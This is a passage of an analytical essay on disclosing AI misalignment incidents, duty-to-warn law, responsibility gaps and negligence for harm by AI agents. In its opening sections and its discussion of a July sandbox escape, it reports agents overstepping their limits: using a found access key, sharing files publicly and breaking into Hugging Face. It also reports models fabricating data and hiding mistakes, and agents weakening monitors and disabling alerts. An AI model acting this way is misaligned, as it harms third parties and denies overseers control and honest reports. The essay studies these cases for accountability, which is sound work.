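OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September. OpenAI uses "misalignment" for behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether anyone outside OpenAI was affected. They also decide whether to publish.

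Under OpenAI's system for disclosing AI misalignment incidents, cases that are ready for disclosure should appear within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed deadline, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI does not promise to publish every odd output, and it can publish before it has explained or fixed the behaviour.

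It released six reports with the framework:

- An unreleased research model inserted instructions into the summaries it used to continue its own work, telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During the training of the GPT-5.6 series, models wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from users.
- A model looking for earnings figures in a California county found an exposed access key and used it without permission. When that failed, it invented the figures and presented them as real data.
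- A model that had correctly answered a question about large lakes needed a web source to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.
- Models used a software repository as a message board.
- Agents whose task allowed only local files shared them through a public file-hosting site.

These cases took much longer to reach the public than the new targets allow. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered the first on 9 August, 38 days before publication, and the access key and lakes cases on 25 May, 114 days before publication. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates what appears to be the lakes case to October 2025, so OpenAI may have taken seven months to notice it, a delay that a deadline counted from discovery would not limit.

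OpenAI cautioned that the six reports were not a full list and did not show how often such incidents happen or how severe the incidents covered by the framework can be. None describes a breach on the scale of the one involving Hugging Face. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that, according to the company, that incident would have gone into the category for complex investigations involving third parties. The framework's tightest deadlines therefore apply to the cases that matter least to outsiders.

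A flexible date for the public account is reasonable, because a serious case takes longer to understand and premature publication can expose a victim who has not finished repairs. Neither reason justifies delaying the private warning to the victim. Kwon promised the Australian committee that OpenAI would notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. That is a better rule than anything in the published timetable, though there is no penalty for breaking it.

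The framework has since led to at least one awkward disclosure. On 20 October OpenAI announced that agents doing internal coding work had weakened a monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI listed no outside victims and admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Other developers could check their own monitors at once, which is the main benefit of publishing before the cause is known.

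### Warning of danger from a user

A developer may also learn that one of its users is dangerous. Unlike an AI agent, the user has a claim to privacy, and the people at risk may have no connection with the company.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia. Five of them were pupils at the local secondary school. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. On 21 September the province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* quotes the claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP [the federal police] could have prevented the tragedy".

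The complaint alleges that OpenAI's reviewers found the user a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that the company's leaders refused because the case did not meet a higher threshold for "credible and imminent" threats. OpenAI closed the account, but the user opened another. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* adds that OpenAI cited the user's privacy, although its policy allowed it to share data with authorities to protect the public. It also reports that Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. No court has yet tested the allegations.

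The legal origin of this claim is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the university's Berkeley health service that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly held the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if that requires breaching the patient's confidentiality.

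OpenAI can argue that its position is very different from a therapist's. The therapist's duty grew out of a professional relationship with one patient, whereas a chatbot company has enormous numbers of users and has examined none of them. People also write crime stories, vent their anger and ask for help with violent thoughts, and some would stop asking for help if they expected to be reported to the police. A wrong report can do harm, especially to someone who is mentally ill. In California, the duty to warn also depends partly on whether there is an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn a neighbourhood about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child there and then did so.

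The province's best reply is that, if the complaint is accurate, OpenAI's own staff had already read the conversations and identified this user as a credible danger, so the company did not have to guess which of its many angry users to report. The requirement of imminence is also hard to defend, because a company that waits until violence is imminent will usually be too late to prevent it. The attack came about eight months after the first flag, and *Tarasoff* itself involved a gap of weeks.

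A duty to report only threats that human reviewers have judged credible would spare users from automated referrals to the police. It would also give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers, since they could not be liable for failing to report a threat that nobody had reviewed. Lawmakers could prevent this by also requiring a minimum standard of review, but companies would then have to read more private conversations.

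### Why a company might stay silent

The same incentive affects disclosure of a company's own failures, because every notice tells a possible claimant whom to sue. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company *D* in claims and lost business, the chance of its coming out anyway is *q*, and the penalty for hiding it is *P*. A company that considers only money will stay silent when

*q* × (*D* + *P*) < *D*

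If *D* is $20 million, *q* is 10 per cent and the penalty is $1 million, New York's figure for a first failure to report, then silence has an expected cost of $2.1 million and disclosure costs $20 million. Disclosure would become cheaper only if the penalty exceeded $180 million or, with the penalty still at $1 million, the chance of exposure rose above about 95 per cent. Real companies have somewhat more reason to disclose than this calculation suggests, because customers and juries punish concealment, but that punishment would have to be very severe to make up the difference.

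OpenAI's record in 2026 partly fits this reasoning. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation, so exposure was close to certain, and OpenAI announced its role the day after confirming it. It kept quiet about the wiki, which hardly anyone visited, and acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages, only after outsiders had reported it. But it emailed Services Australia about a breach that the agency had not noticed and might never have found. Self-interest alone does not easily explain that email, though OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny by then and may have expected the story to leak.

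Fear of lawsuits also affects what investigators write down. In the United States, lawyer–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a company cannot make a server log secret by sending it to a lawyer. But it can have its lawyers commission the investigation and then resist handing over the findings, though this sometimes fails. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give claimants a consultant's report on a large data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. A cautious company may therefore keep the legal investigation separate, or ask for less in writing.

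When a report leaves out why staff acted as they did, victims and other developers lose the part they could learn from. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face disclosed that on-call staff had advised against stopping the run in June, but did not explain why. There is no evidence that lawyers caused the omission, but a company expecting a negligence claim would have good reason to leave out the explanation.

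### What aviation does

Aviation has tried to solve this problem by protecting people who report mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA also usually waives the fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

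The equivalent for AI would be a neutral body to which developers and their staff could report near-misses without fear of punishment. It would suit events like the one in May 2026, when a team at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet from their sandbox. Nobody outside OpenAI had yet suffered a serious breach, and with a report, other developers could have checked their own systems for something similar.

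The analogy has limits. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so NASA can hide who sent a report, but so few companies train frontier models that a few technical details may identify the one involved. Pilots also have a strong reason to be honest about danger because they share it with their passengers, whereas a developer's staff are usually safe from their own agents. Finally, aviation protects people who make inadvertent mistakes. Skimping on monitoring to save money is a business decision, and granting a developer immunity for it would remove part of its reason to take care.

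Those who want mandatory reporting with penalties can also cite aviation. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident immediately. They remain liable to victims' families, but federal law bars claimants from using the Board's accident report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence in a claim for damages. Claimants can still prove the facts in other ways.

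This combination would suit AI better than either approach alone. Developers would have to notify a victim within a day or two of having good reason to think that their agent had broken in, and the penalty for failing to do so would outweigh the gain from silence. They would report near-misses to the neutral body under protection, and its conclusions would be inadmissible in court. Australia's government was considering mandatory reporting of AI cybersecurity incidents in October, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome the change. Companies can sincerely support such a rule and still press for a high reporting threshold, so how the rule defines an incident will matter more than whether they support it.

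### Employees who raise concerns

Mandatory reporting works only if someone can tell when a company has broken the rule, and that person is usually an employee. Insiders who are free to speak therefore raise *q* in the inequality above, but often they have not been free to do so. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign, or later broke, an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

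SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law itself. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The attorney general may send employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The reports are exempt from public records requests, which helps protect both the employee and the company.

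The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a contractor, or an engineer on another team who finds an agents' message board. An employee reporting a danger must also reasonably believe that it arises from a catastrophic risk. Someone at OpenAI who wanted to warn Canberra in August about the Medicare portal could hardly have claimed that more than 50 lives were at stake. California's general whistleblower law might have helped, but only if the employee reasonably believed that OpenAI had broken an American law or regulation.

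European whistleblower protection is broader. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and the directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if they first reported through official channels without result or have good reason to fear imminent danger to the public.

SB 53 gives no such protection for talking to journalists, although much of the Tumbler Ridge story came out that way. British Columbia's claim that leaders overruled the safety team relies on OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report.

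## Whether anyone is to blame for what nobody intended

What insiders knew matters for blame as well as for disclosure. If British Columbia's account is right, people at OpenAI read a future killer's conversations and decided not to call the police, so there are people who could be accused. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to judge. Nobody at OpenAI ordered or wanted it, and few people think the agents themselves can deserve blame. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether such cases leave a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be blamed.

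### The responsibility gap

The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. In outline, his argument is this:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could foresee what would happen.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine do not control its particular acts.
3. They cannot foresee those acts either.
4. The machine is not to blame, because it is not a moral agent.
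5. Some of the harms that learning machines cause therefore have nobody to blame.

Matthias says little about the fourth step, because his subject is the human side of the relationship. He argues that with an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who is responsible. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. Sometimes the manual is only a common understanding. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

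A learning machine does things that no manual describes. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adjusts its own settings to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had learned from the people in that building. The mistake is not exactly a defect either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

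Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, although its own analysis clearly shows they want to surrender. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds nobody to charge in the pilot's place. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would do after learning from experience. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending it out, as an officer does when firing long-range artillery, but the aircraft, unlike a shell, chose its own target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concludes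 that using such weapons would be wrong.

Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom nobody blames for what their children do after leaving home. Parents escape blame because the grown child can be blamed instead. A dog cannot be blamed, and its unpredictability does not excuse an owner who lets it loose in a playground. If a machine cannot be blamed either, its programmers are more like the dog's owner than like the parents.

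### Control over the risk

Nobody at OpenAI chose the individual commands the agents ran on Hugging Face's servers, so the second premise is true of particular acts. But people often control a risk without controlling the act that follows. OpenAI chose the model's training, the exercises, the safeguards and the agents' access to other software. Changing any one of these choices might well have prevented the attack.

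Two writers on autonomous weapons defend this broader idea of control. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm even though no human makes the final decision, and can be responsible because he is in command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the chain of command can settle how to share responsibility for what such weapons do.

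The gap argument fits the lift better than a laboratory test. The lift's manufacturer handed it over to a customer, and the people in the tower then shaped its behaviour. OpenAI's agents ran on the company's systems until they broke out. Most language models also stop learning when their training ends, so a developer can test the same model it will later use. Agents can still gather information during a task and leave it for others, however. Matthias warns that software agents act beyond their creator's "observation horizon", where a fault may go unnoticed. A fault did go unnoticed in July, but partly because OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

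A company can also use a machine's independence as an excuse. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material, and the user, the deployer and the developer can all blame the system's autonomy. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine the human choices behind the system. They would treat its goals as evidence about intent, its ability to predict results as evidence about foresight, and its safety features as evidence about care. A court that used this method in the July case would probably find no sign that anyone intended an attack, but a good deal of evidence about how much care OpenAI had taken.

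### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Matthias concedes that a manufacturer can know statistical facts about its machines, for example that 97 per cent of its lifts work almost perfectly, but he thinks this doesn't help in assigning responsibility because it does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But people often assign blame on the basis of statistical knowledge. A man who drives home drunk does not know whether he will hit anyone. If he kills a cyclist, people blame him because he knew, or should have known, that drunk driving makes crashes more likely. Gaps in knowledge and control are also routine in human life, as *Find the Gap* points out, so hardly anyone would be responsible for anything if such gaps were enough to remove responsibility.

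The difficulty is to decide how precisely a developer must foresee the harm. If it were enough to know that an AI system might do something bad, every developer would be to blame for every accident. If a developer had to foresee which company its agents would attack and through which flaws, no developer would ever be to blame. A sensible standard lies between these extremes, and one way to find it is to ask whether the prediction would have told the developer what to do. "AI may cause harm" does not suggest any particular precaution. "Agents with hacking skills may use our download server to get onto the internet" does, and by July OpenAI had two months of warnings to that effect. (Courts have their own tests of what is foreseeable, which differ in detail.)

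### The wish to punish someone

People who have suffered a serious wrong often want more than compensation. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, distinguishes who should pay from who deserves punishment. Even if insurance or stricter liability rules provide someone to pay, they cannot make anyone deserve punishment.

Danaher cites evidence that people readily see events as somebody's doing, that they will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they care more about what an offender deserves than about what would deter others. He concludes that as machines cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish. But on the view of punishment he adopts, people deserve it only if they acted intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence. He doubts that machines will have the mental capacities to act in any of these ways, and expects that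 their makers will often not have done so either. The result is a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

People have already shown signs of this desire. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished and were not satisfied with fines on banks. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people there threw rocks at another company's self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in part because of her death.

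A strict retributivist can reply that if nobody deserves punishment, then nobody is escaping it, and nothing has gone wrong. Danaher accepts this, but fears that people will find a scapegoat. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues that the intuitions that make people want retribution are unreliable. If so, the right response to an angry public may be to explain why there is nobody to punish.

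People may also get angry at the machine. Danaher recalls a scene in the television comedy *Fawlty Towers* in which a hotel owner thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. He also cites a 2006 experiment in which people assigned more responsibility to a delivery robot when it had more autonomy. A company could exploit this tendency by making its robots look human, so that people blame the robots for what is the company's fault. Newspaper stories about "rogue" agents may have a similar effect, because the word suggests that the agent is a wrongdoer that escaped the control of an innocent company.

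### Whether there is a gap at all

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that autonomous machines create a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents his reasoning as a dilemma in which neither case leaves a gap. If the harm traces back to a human, that person is responsible. If it does not, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, it was a mistake to demand a culprit. Tigard adds that existing practices are flexible enough to cope, since people can take action against designers and users after the event, or change how the machine behaves in future. *Mele’s Digital Zygote* objects that it is unclear how action against designers would track the harm due to the network, whose workings are opaque. It also objects that fixing a faulty network afterwards does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

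Tigard dismisses the demand for a culprit too quickly. The agents in July did things that would be crimes if a person did them, and they did them because of how a company had trained and tested them. That makes the harm different from an earthquake, after which nobody looks for a culprit. It makes sense for a victim to ask who wronged her, even if nobody did.

Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), argues that those who believe in responsibility gaps have not made clear when one occurs or shown why it would matter. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), had already offered some reasons why it would. People who can easily avoid blame have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation and do not know whom to resent. But the point about incentives applies mainly to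 false claims of a gap. In a real one, everybody took proper care, so the prospect of blame would not have made anyone more careful.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that there are four responsibility gaps. Matthias and Sparrow describe the first, the culpability gap, in which nobody is to blame. In the moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their actions because they relied on a system they do not understand, like a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. The public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain a decision to the public because technical experts, often at private companies, now hold the real discretion. The active responsibility gap is a failure to look ahead, as when engineers think only about a system's technical benefits and not about their duty to prevent harm.

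Any of these gaps can exist without the others. If an inquiry found that one manager at OpenAI was plainly to blame for resuming the July tests, that would close the culpability gap, but there might still be nobody who could fully explain why training had produced agents that behaved this way. Active responsibility is probably the most useful of the four for a developer, because it concerns what staff notice and do before anyone is hurt. For preventing harm, it matters more whether the team that noticed OpenAI's agents on the internet in May thought it was their job to act than whether the team is later judged guilty.

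### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Large organisations had trouble assigning blame long before machine learning. In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many people each contribute a little to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson argued that officials are still personally responsible for their own contributions, and that the involvement of others is often a poor excuse.

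A responsibility gap differs from the problem of many hands, in which the people involved had enough control and knowledge between them for someone to be to blame, but no single person had much of either. In a gap, even all of them together did not have enough. The test is whether one person who had done all the jobs, and knew everything that anyone in the organisation knew, would be to blame. If so, the problem is many hands.

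By this test, the Hugging Face attack was mainly a case of many hands. Someone who had known about every warning since May and still resumed the tests on 7 July without better safeguards would clearly deserve blame. But at OpenAI, different people received different warnings. Some blame may belong to the managers who arranged the work so that a warning to one team did not reach another. The company itself may also deserve blame, if an organised group can know things and make choices collectively, as the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue.

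Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its designers.

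The Uber crash in Arizona is a partial example. The car's software failed to identify Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night, and the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was not watching the road. Federal investigators blamed Vasquez for being distracted by her phone, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for its weak safety culture. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had done something wrong, but many people had helped to cause the failure and only she faced a criminal penalty.

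In the July case, the people most likely to be blamed are the on-call staff who advised on 27 June against stopping the run. Their advice looks bad in hindsight and is easy to describe in one sentence. Judging it fairly would require knowing what instructions and support their managers gave them. A small contractor, such as Irregular in Meta's case, could likewise take the blame for a large developer.

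### Two developers who take the same risk

Suppose two developers run the same test on similar models, with the same hole in the sandbox. One developer's agents find the hole and wreck a stranger's business, while the other's happen not to find it. Most people would blame the first developer more, though this seems unfair because both developers did exactly the same thing.

People generally accept that nobody is to blame for what lies outside their control, yet they blame a reckless driver who kills a child far more than one who drives just as recklessly along an empty street. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem "moral luck" in two 1976 papers.

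Part of the explanation is that harm is evidence of carelessness. Suppose outsiders think a developer is as likely to be careful as careless, and that the chance of an escape is 1 per cent if it is careful and 20 per cent if careless. After an escape, the probability that it was careless rises from 50 to about 95 per cent. If nothing happens, the probability falls only to about 45 per cent. Outsiders are therefore right to suspect the unlucky developer more. But once investigators know from both companies' records how careful each one was, they learn nothing more about either company's conduct from the outcome.

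The philosopher Michael Zimmerman suggests that the unlucky person is responsible for more things but is not more blameworthy. On this view, both developers are equally to blame for running a careless test, and the unlucky one is also to blame for a ruined business. This seems right, and it explains why the unlucky developer owes the victim something that the lucky one does not, even though both behaved equally badly.

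The same reasoning applies within a single company. The decision to resume testing on 7 July would have been just as wise or foolish if no Hugging Face user had left a password or key exposed for an agent to find three days later. If blame depends on the risk people took, serious near-misses deserve the same scrutiny as disasters. They rarely get it, because without a victim, usually nobody outside the company asks questions.

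### Three cases

In the first case, a developer's agent escapes in a way that nobody had imagined. The developer runs its tests on rented machines with no route to the internet, pays outside experts to try to break out, and watches every run. An agent gets into another customer's files through a new type of flaw in the processor that the two customers share. Staff stop it within ten minutes and tell the customer that day, but the files are gone.

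The gap argument succeeds here. The developer chose to run the test, but taking a risk is not wrong if the activity is worth doing and the precautions are good. Ryan Calo, a law professor who studies autonomous systems, warns of "victims without perpetrators" in cases like this. According to The Indian Express, he thinks negligence could be hard to prove when a model behaves harmfully for the first time, and some criminal charges would also require proof of intent.

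The size of the harm does not by itself change this. If the lost files belonged to a hospital and patients died, the developer would be no more to blame. That is hard to accept, and people would look for someone to punish. But blame does depend on how much harm the developer should have expected to be possible. Precautions that are adequate for a model that can damage files would be recklessly weak for one that could shut down a power grid.

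Few real cases will be as clear-cut as this one. Developers can plead ignorance only once for each kind of harm, and after the incidents of 2026 none of them can plausibly claim that escape itself is unheard of. Ignorance is also no excuse if the developer didn't know because it hadn't looked.

In the second case, agents have already escaped once. The developer repairs the flaw they used and resumes testing, and a week later they get out through a different flaw and attack a stranger. Nobody could have known about the second flaw, but the first escape showed that the agents would look for ways out and were good enough to find them. Someone who knew this and resumed testing without stronger barriers is to blame for the harm that followed. If the person who resumed the tests had never heard about the first escape, much of the blame moves to whoever failed to pass on the warning or had set up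 no way to do so. The events of July resemble this case more closely than the first case.

The third case involves open weights. A stranger downloads a model, trains away its safeguards, connects it to hacking tools and tells it to make money. The model locks a clinic's records and demands a ransom. Nobody can trace the stranger, so the clinic has no one to confront, but there is no responsibility gap because the stranger is fully to blame. Sparrow's comparison with parents works much better here, because a competent adult's choices came between the developer's actions and the harm. The developer is still to blame for publishing the weights if it knew the model could do this without its safeguards, unless the benefits justified the risk. It would have a better defence if equally capable models were already freely available.

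If the stranger's purpose was innocent, blame is harder to assign. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure computer code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Suppose a small business alters an open model to handle its invoices, and the change unexpectedly causes the model to break into a supplier's accounts. The business did not understand the model, and the developer did not know about the change. Both may have acted reasonably. This is not just a problem of many hands, because they might not have seen the danger even if they had pooled what they knew. As more people alter and combine models, this may become the most common kind of true gap, at least until developers learn which changes are dangerous.

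### Taking responsibility without being at fault

A person who is not to blame may still owe something to the victim. Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Other people will rightly tell him that he could not have helped it, but they would think something was wrong with him if he agreed at once and drove on with no more regret than a passer-by. Susan Wolf, in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), argues that a decent person accepts the consequences of their actions as their own to some extent, even when they are not to blame, and offers to do something about the harm.

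A developer has more reason than the driver to take responsibility. It chose to build and run the system, it expects to profit, and it usually knows more than anyone else about what happened. In the processor case, the developer should apologise, explain how its agent got in, and help to restore the files, without waiting for proof that it did anything wrong. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* takes a similar approach to medical systems. When a harm would otherwise be no one's responsibility, it assigns responsibility to the people involved in designing or using the system.

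Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. A developer could do the same by naming a senior executive who will answer for everything its agents do during a test.

Such a promise cannot make the executive deserve punishment for something she could not have prevented, and punishing her anyway would only give the public a willing scapegoat. But it can give victims someone who must meet them, answer their questions and see that the company repairs the damage. She would also need to know about every serious warning and have the power to stop any test. Otherwise, she would be in much the same position as the operator in the Uber car.

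## Negligence and defective products

Unless an executive has voluntarily agreed to answer for whatever an agent does, a victim who wants money from the developer usually has to prove a legal wrong. The most likely wrong in an agent's intrusion is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom the developer owed it. The victim must prove all four elements of negligence: the developer owed the victim a duty of care, the developer breached that duty, the breach caused the harm, and the law compensates that kind of harm.

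### What lawyers have to go on

No court appears to have directly decided a case about loss caused by an AI agent, according to the Solicitors Journal, so lawyers argue from older cases about barges, yachts and power cables. Their main guide in England is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues and published on 7 July 2026. It covers only harm that nobody intended. The statement does not bind any court, but the Taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is a senior judge (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026), and lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect it to be highly influential.

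According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce concluded that judges can deal with AI by extending existing rules case by case. It expects contracts to settle most disputes between firms in the supply chain, and negligence law to apply where no contract does. The victim of an intrusion by an AI system will rarely have a useful contract with the system's developer.

American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, differs from state to state. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer for developers and policymakers by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains its basic features and considers how they apply to models that cause large-scale harm or help people cause it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that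 clearly applies to AI developers today, and that it suits them better than the alternatives if judges adapt it. He is also a reporter for an American Law Institute project on AI, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. American judges often follow the institute's summaries of the law.

### Duty

Claimants in the United States start with an advantage. In California, according to an analysis by the state legislature, everyone is generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Ramakrishnan points out that this duty covers whatever a developer does with a model, including storing it and using it internally, whether or not the developer sells it.

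English judges place more weight on whether there is a connection between the parties. The Taskforce thinks the developer of a narrow tool, such as one that helps radiologists read scans, may owe patients a duty if it should know that the tool makes harmful errors that radiologists will struggle to spot. It thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because customers can use such a model in so many ways. That reasoning would not help OpenAI much in the July case, because OpenAI itself chose the use, which was hacking.

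The closest English precedent may be *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970). Young offenders on an island escaped at night, allegedly while the officers in charge were in bed, and damaged a yacht moored nearby. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care, since boys trying to leave an island are likely to interfere with the nearest boats. An AI agent trying to leave a sandbox is in a similar position, except that it could reach almost any computer on the internet. A&O Shearman notes that English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indefinite class of people, and a developer would argue that everyone online is such a class.

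The claimant would try to describe a smaller class. Sites that may hold a hacking test's solutions or scoring code are obvious targets for agents stuck on that test, and a company that hosts AI datasets is one of the most obvious. This seems a better argument than saying that OpenAI should have had everyone in mind.

### Breach and the Hand formula

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would have taken. The best-known way of working this out comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, hit a tanker and sank. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent when

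*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that pausing a test would cost a developer $10 million, and that an escape would do $200 million of harm. If the chance of an escape is 2 per cent, the expected harm is $4 million and the developer may carry on. Then its agents take over an internal server, and the chance rises to 20 per cent. The expected harm is now $40 million, so the developer is negligent if it does not pause. The threshold is 5 per cent, where the expected harm equals the cost of pausing. The formula includes all the harm, even the part that falls on strangers, which a developer considering only its own interests would leave out.

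This version assumes that pausing removes the danger completely. If it doesn't, *P* should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. A pause that lowers the chance of an escape from 20 to 5 per cent prevents $30 million of expected harm, so the law requires it. If nobody repairs anything during the pause and the chance falls only to 16 per cent, the pause prevents $8 million of expected harm, which is less than it costs.

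The claimant chooses which missed precaution to argue about, and has a stronger case if it would have taken little money or effort. Hugging Face's lawyers could argue that on 7 July OpenAI should have resumed cyber evaluations only in a sandbox with no path to the internet, or that someone should have watched the agents closely for the first few days. They would not have to show that OpenAI should have abandoned the evaluations. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, which discusses the July attack alongside the Taskforce's statement, lists similar questions about controls, testing, monitoring and human oversight.

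OpenAI's lawyers would reply that *B* was larger than it looks, because an offline test is less realistic and teaches the developer less. They might also cite a limit on the formula. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* maintains that current American law does not treat simply not building or deploying a system as a reasonable precaution. But a two-week halt to find out how agents keep escaping looks more like keeping a man on the barge than like deciding not to build or deploy the system at all.

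A developer may also argue that it did what its competitors did. Industry practice is good evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners liable for sending tugs to sea without working radios, although few tugs then carried them, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The practices that American agencies published in October 2026 came too late to set the standard for conduct in July. They are voluntary, but a developer that ignores them now will have to explain why.

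### When nobody knows the probability

Nobody can measure *P* for a new kind of accident, so the formula is less exact than it looks. In the example above, an expert who puts the chance of an escape at 3 per cent and one who puts it at 10 per cent reach opposite answers, and there are too few past escapes for either to prove the other wrong. A court then has to decide which estimate a reasonable developer would have acted on.

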